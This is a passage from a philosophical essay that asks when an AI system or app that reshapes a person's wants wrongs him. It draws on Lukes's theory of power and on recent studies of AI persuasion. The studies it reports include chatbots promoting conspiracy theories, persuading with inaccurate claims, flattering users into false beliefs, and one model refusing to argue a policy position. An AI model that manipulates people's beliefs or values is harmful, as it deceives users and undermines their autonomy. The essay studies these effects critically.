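The rule closest to Lukes's 1974 test uses what Martin would have wanted without the system. This protects him from the app, but it treats whatever would have happened anyway as acceptable, which is neutral only if nobody else has been shaping his wants. In Gary, what would have happened anyway was decades of life in a company town. If an AI tutor had explained to the contented resident what smoke does to lungs, and he had then wanted clean air, this rule would have measured the result against the wants he had before the lesson.

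Carroll and colleagues proposed the rule that every possible version of the person must accept the result. They concede that inaction may be the only policy that satisfies it. The rule also gives a veto to versions of Martin who never exist.

### Opinions, behaviour and lasting wants

Experiments have so far measured much smaller changes than Martin's, most of them in political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first, AI systems and humans argued for British policy positions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The humans included champion debaters, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters moved opinion by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems by about 13.

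Most of this effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36 to 42 per cent of an older model's effect remained after one month, which fits a gradual decline.

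People also knew they were discussing politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the third dimension of power. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks with that chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Part of the difference may be that the secret chatbot argued only when users raised the subject.

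In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use AI. This is weak evidence by itself, because successful hidden influence would be hard to notice. But the eight-week experiment could have detected such influence, and it found very little.

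Changing what people do is different from changing what they want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of two experiments, a short conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. Someone who has long favoured disarmament can sign after a reminder without acquiring a new want.

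In a similar test in the study with the debaters, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues detected neither effect when people faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

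None of these experiments followed a person's basic tastes or values over several years. The closest evidence comes from ordinary chatbot use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to give the user a false picture of reality, the most common of the three effects at that level. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three.

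The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for example, sent a partner a message the chatbot had written and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in which a chatbot had distorted someone's value judgements.

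That last result is the most relevant to Martin, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because the method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had changed completely would see no problem to report, so the circularity affects the measurement as well as the theory.

The users' ratings fit this explanation. Users gave more approval than average to conversations in which they adopted false beliefs, and most of them went on believing. They gave much less to conversations in which they acted against their values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. So approval seems to reflect whether users noticed a problem, and it can be high even when there was one.

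This matters because developers use people's ratings to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will like and is used in that training. They gave it answers to 360 prompts written to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how often the chatbot did so. The test gave no strong sign of the incentive to change people that Carroll and colleagues describe, but the preference model also did little to discourage the behaviour.

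### Whether anyone has power over Martin

Suppose that nobody at the app company wanted Martin to give up his garden. Engineers set the system to increase viewing time, and it learned to do so by changing people's tastes. In the 2025 preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes says that we attribute social power to human agents, whether individuals or groups, not to "machines or algorithms". His reasons are that we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests. On this view, the app has no power over Martin.

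The company may still have power over Martin, because Lukes does not require power to be deliberate. He requires only that the agent could have acted differently and could have found out the consequences. A company that records every video Martin watches can find out whether his habits are changing, and it could ask a sample of users each year what they value. After Carroll and Sharma's work, it would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

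Lukes declines to say much more about AI, except that it gives people with the expertise to use it power over people without that expertise. He cites an argument by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large AI models are a cultural and social technology, like print or libraries, and not intelligent agents. He adds that the models cannot stand back and distinguish what is moral from what is merely customary.

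Some models refuse to argue for certain positions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.6 refused, in five of ten test runs, to campaign for a flat tax that would cost poorer people more. We can leave open whether this counts as moral judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive models could tilt public debates by deciding which positions the models will argue for. This supports Lukes's practice of looking for the power in the company. If an AI system one day had interests of its own and could answer for its conduct, his reasons for excluding machines would no longer apply to it.

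Lukes's view has more difficulty when no single company could have made a difference. Suppose ten companies compete for viewing time, and any one that stopped changing people's tastes would lose its users to the other nine. Hayward and Lukes disagree about a similar case, the housing markets of older American cities, which put poor and Black residents at a disadvantage. Lukes finds power there only to the extent that identifiable people or groups, such as landlords who discriminate or officials who neglect the problem, could have acted otherwise and changed the result. He calls the rest structure, the unplanned outcome of many separate decisions by buyers, lenders and others.

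Hayward replies that people made these structures and can often change them. She thinks students of power should examine any structural limits on freedom that are "significant, inegalitarian, and remediable", even if nobody in particular is to blame. Her approach would include the competition between the ten companies, at least if it limits some people's freedom much more than others'.

Lukes and Hayward are closer than they first appear, since both accept that people can share political responsibility for an outcome without any of them being at fault. Lukes could also say that a legislature able to regulate all ten companies has power over Martin if it does nothing. His approach is more useful to a court, which needs a defendant, while Hayward's seems better earlier, when people can see that something has gone wrong but do not yet know who could fix it.

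Users also take part in changing themselves. In most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting reality, users sought the chatbot's agreement and then built on it. The chatbot may still have power over them, since a courtier can influence a king by agreeing with everything he says. But users' participation makes it harder to tell what they would have believed without the chatbot, because some would have looked for agreement elsewhere.

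Whichever definition we choose, we still need to know whether the change was against Martin's interests.

### Informed choice

To choose with full information, Martin would now have to know that he would value the feed at 12 once the app had changed him. Unlike the ice cream in Sobel's argument, the feed works by changing him, so the argument may not support choosing the feed even though he would like it if he tried it.

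Railton's informed adviser doesn't settle the matter, because Martin's wants change. An adviser who shares his current love of gardening may tell him to delete the app, while one who shares his later wants may tell him to keep watching, even though both know the same facts.

It also matters who supplies the information. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and people could barely tell when a partner was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The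 models could move belief substantially in either direction. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as the more informative, so they can evidently feel well informed while being misled.

Getting the information from someone other than the influencer solves this part of the problem fairly well. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of the conspiracy arguments. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

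The problem of the two Martins needs a different repair. We can ask today's Martin about the change itself, not only how much he would enjoy the feed or the guitar tonight. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express a preference about such a change. Martin may value an evening of practice at 2 and still want to become a guitarist. He may also dread becoming a man who prefers videos to his friends, even if he knows he would enjoy it. If so, he can approve of the guitar and reject the feed, so a designer doesn't have to decide for him.

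Asking for consent in advance seems to be the best repair available for informed choice, but it relies on the person's judgment before the change. A woman in Andhra Pradesh who approved of deference might have refused in advance to join any group that would make her question it. Asking for her consent first would then have protected the people who taught her to defer. Prior consent is a good defence against new influence, but it can't protect people from influence that has already shaped what they want. The most we can do for someone in her position is to offer small changes that she can reverse, such as a first meeting that she is free to leave.

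### Basic goods

Judged by a list of basic goods, what is good for Martin doesn't depend on his preferences. If the feed makes him lose sleep and friends, it is bad for him even if he later scores it at 12. Learning the guitar develops a skill and may bring him new friends. This is the only one of the three standards that an app cannot satisfy just by changing Martin's mind.

But suppose he sleeps as well as before, sees his friends as often, and has only swapped weeding for watching videos of steam trains. Most lists of basic goods don't cover the choice between those two activities. We could object that the app took away his control over his own life, but that objection is about how the app changed him, and it would apply equally if the app had made him a keener gardener.

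The circularity can also return when people decide what belongs on the list. Sen and Gilabert both look to the people affected to settle this. If the company's chatbots spend years telling people that friendship is overrated, fewer of them may agree to include it. Gilabert can rightly reply that friendship would still be good for them, whatever they agreed, but this would not help a society that could no longer notice the mistake.

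One solution is to rely mainly on goods whose loss we can measure without asking anyone's opinion, such as sleep or healthy lungs. Before a company releases a system, a regulator could also decide which losses would count against it, so that the system can't influence the criteria. This works for the version of the feed that keeps Martin up until three in the morning. It doesn't settle the case of the steam trains, though perhaps it shouldn't.

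### How the want came about

We can instead ask how Martin came to prefer the feed. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. A guitar teacher who tells Martin why scales matter gives him reasons. The app identifies the videos he can't stop watching and shows him more of them, without giving him any reason to prefer them to his garden.

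This explains why the app is objectionable without saying that videos are bad. But a guitar app could hook Martin with the same methods, just as the health ministry could use the soft-drinks company's. If the method is what matters, we have to condemn both apps or neither.

Influence can also look sound in each conversation and still be one-sided overall. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect shrank markedly only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or counterarguments, which suggests that people were responding to reasons. That is encouraging, but a chatbot that can draw on many true facts can still be selective about which ones it mentions. If it replies within a second at several times the length of a human message, few people will check what it left out.

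Telling people what the system is trying to do is the obvious remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The second study used British policy issues and showed participants the chatbot's actual instructions, so the two results may be compatible.

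Disclosure is useful whatever the result, because it lets researchers apply Williams's test of whether people keep a belief once they know how they came to hold it.

There may be no persuasive intent behind the feed for the company to disclose. It could truthfully tell Martin only that people like him tend to keep watching such videos. Letting independent researchers see what the system showed him and how his choices changed afterwards would help more. Martin could also spend a month without the app, read the researchers' findings, and then decide whether he wants it back. A decision to stay off it would be good evidence against the feed, but a decision to return would be weaker evidence in its favour, because people who give up smoking for a month often want cigarettes back too.

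He might learn exactly how the app changed him, be in excellent health, and still prefer the trains. We could then criticise the company for changing him without asking, but we would have little basis for saying he is worse off.
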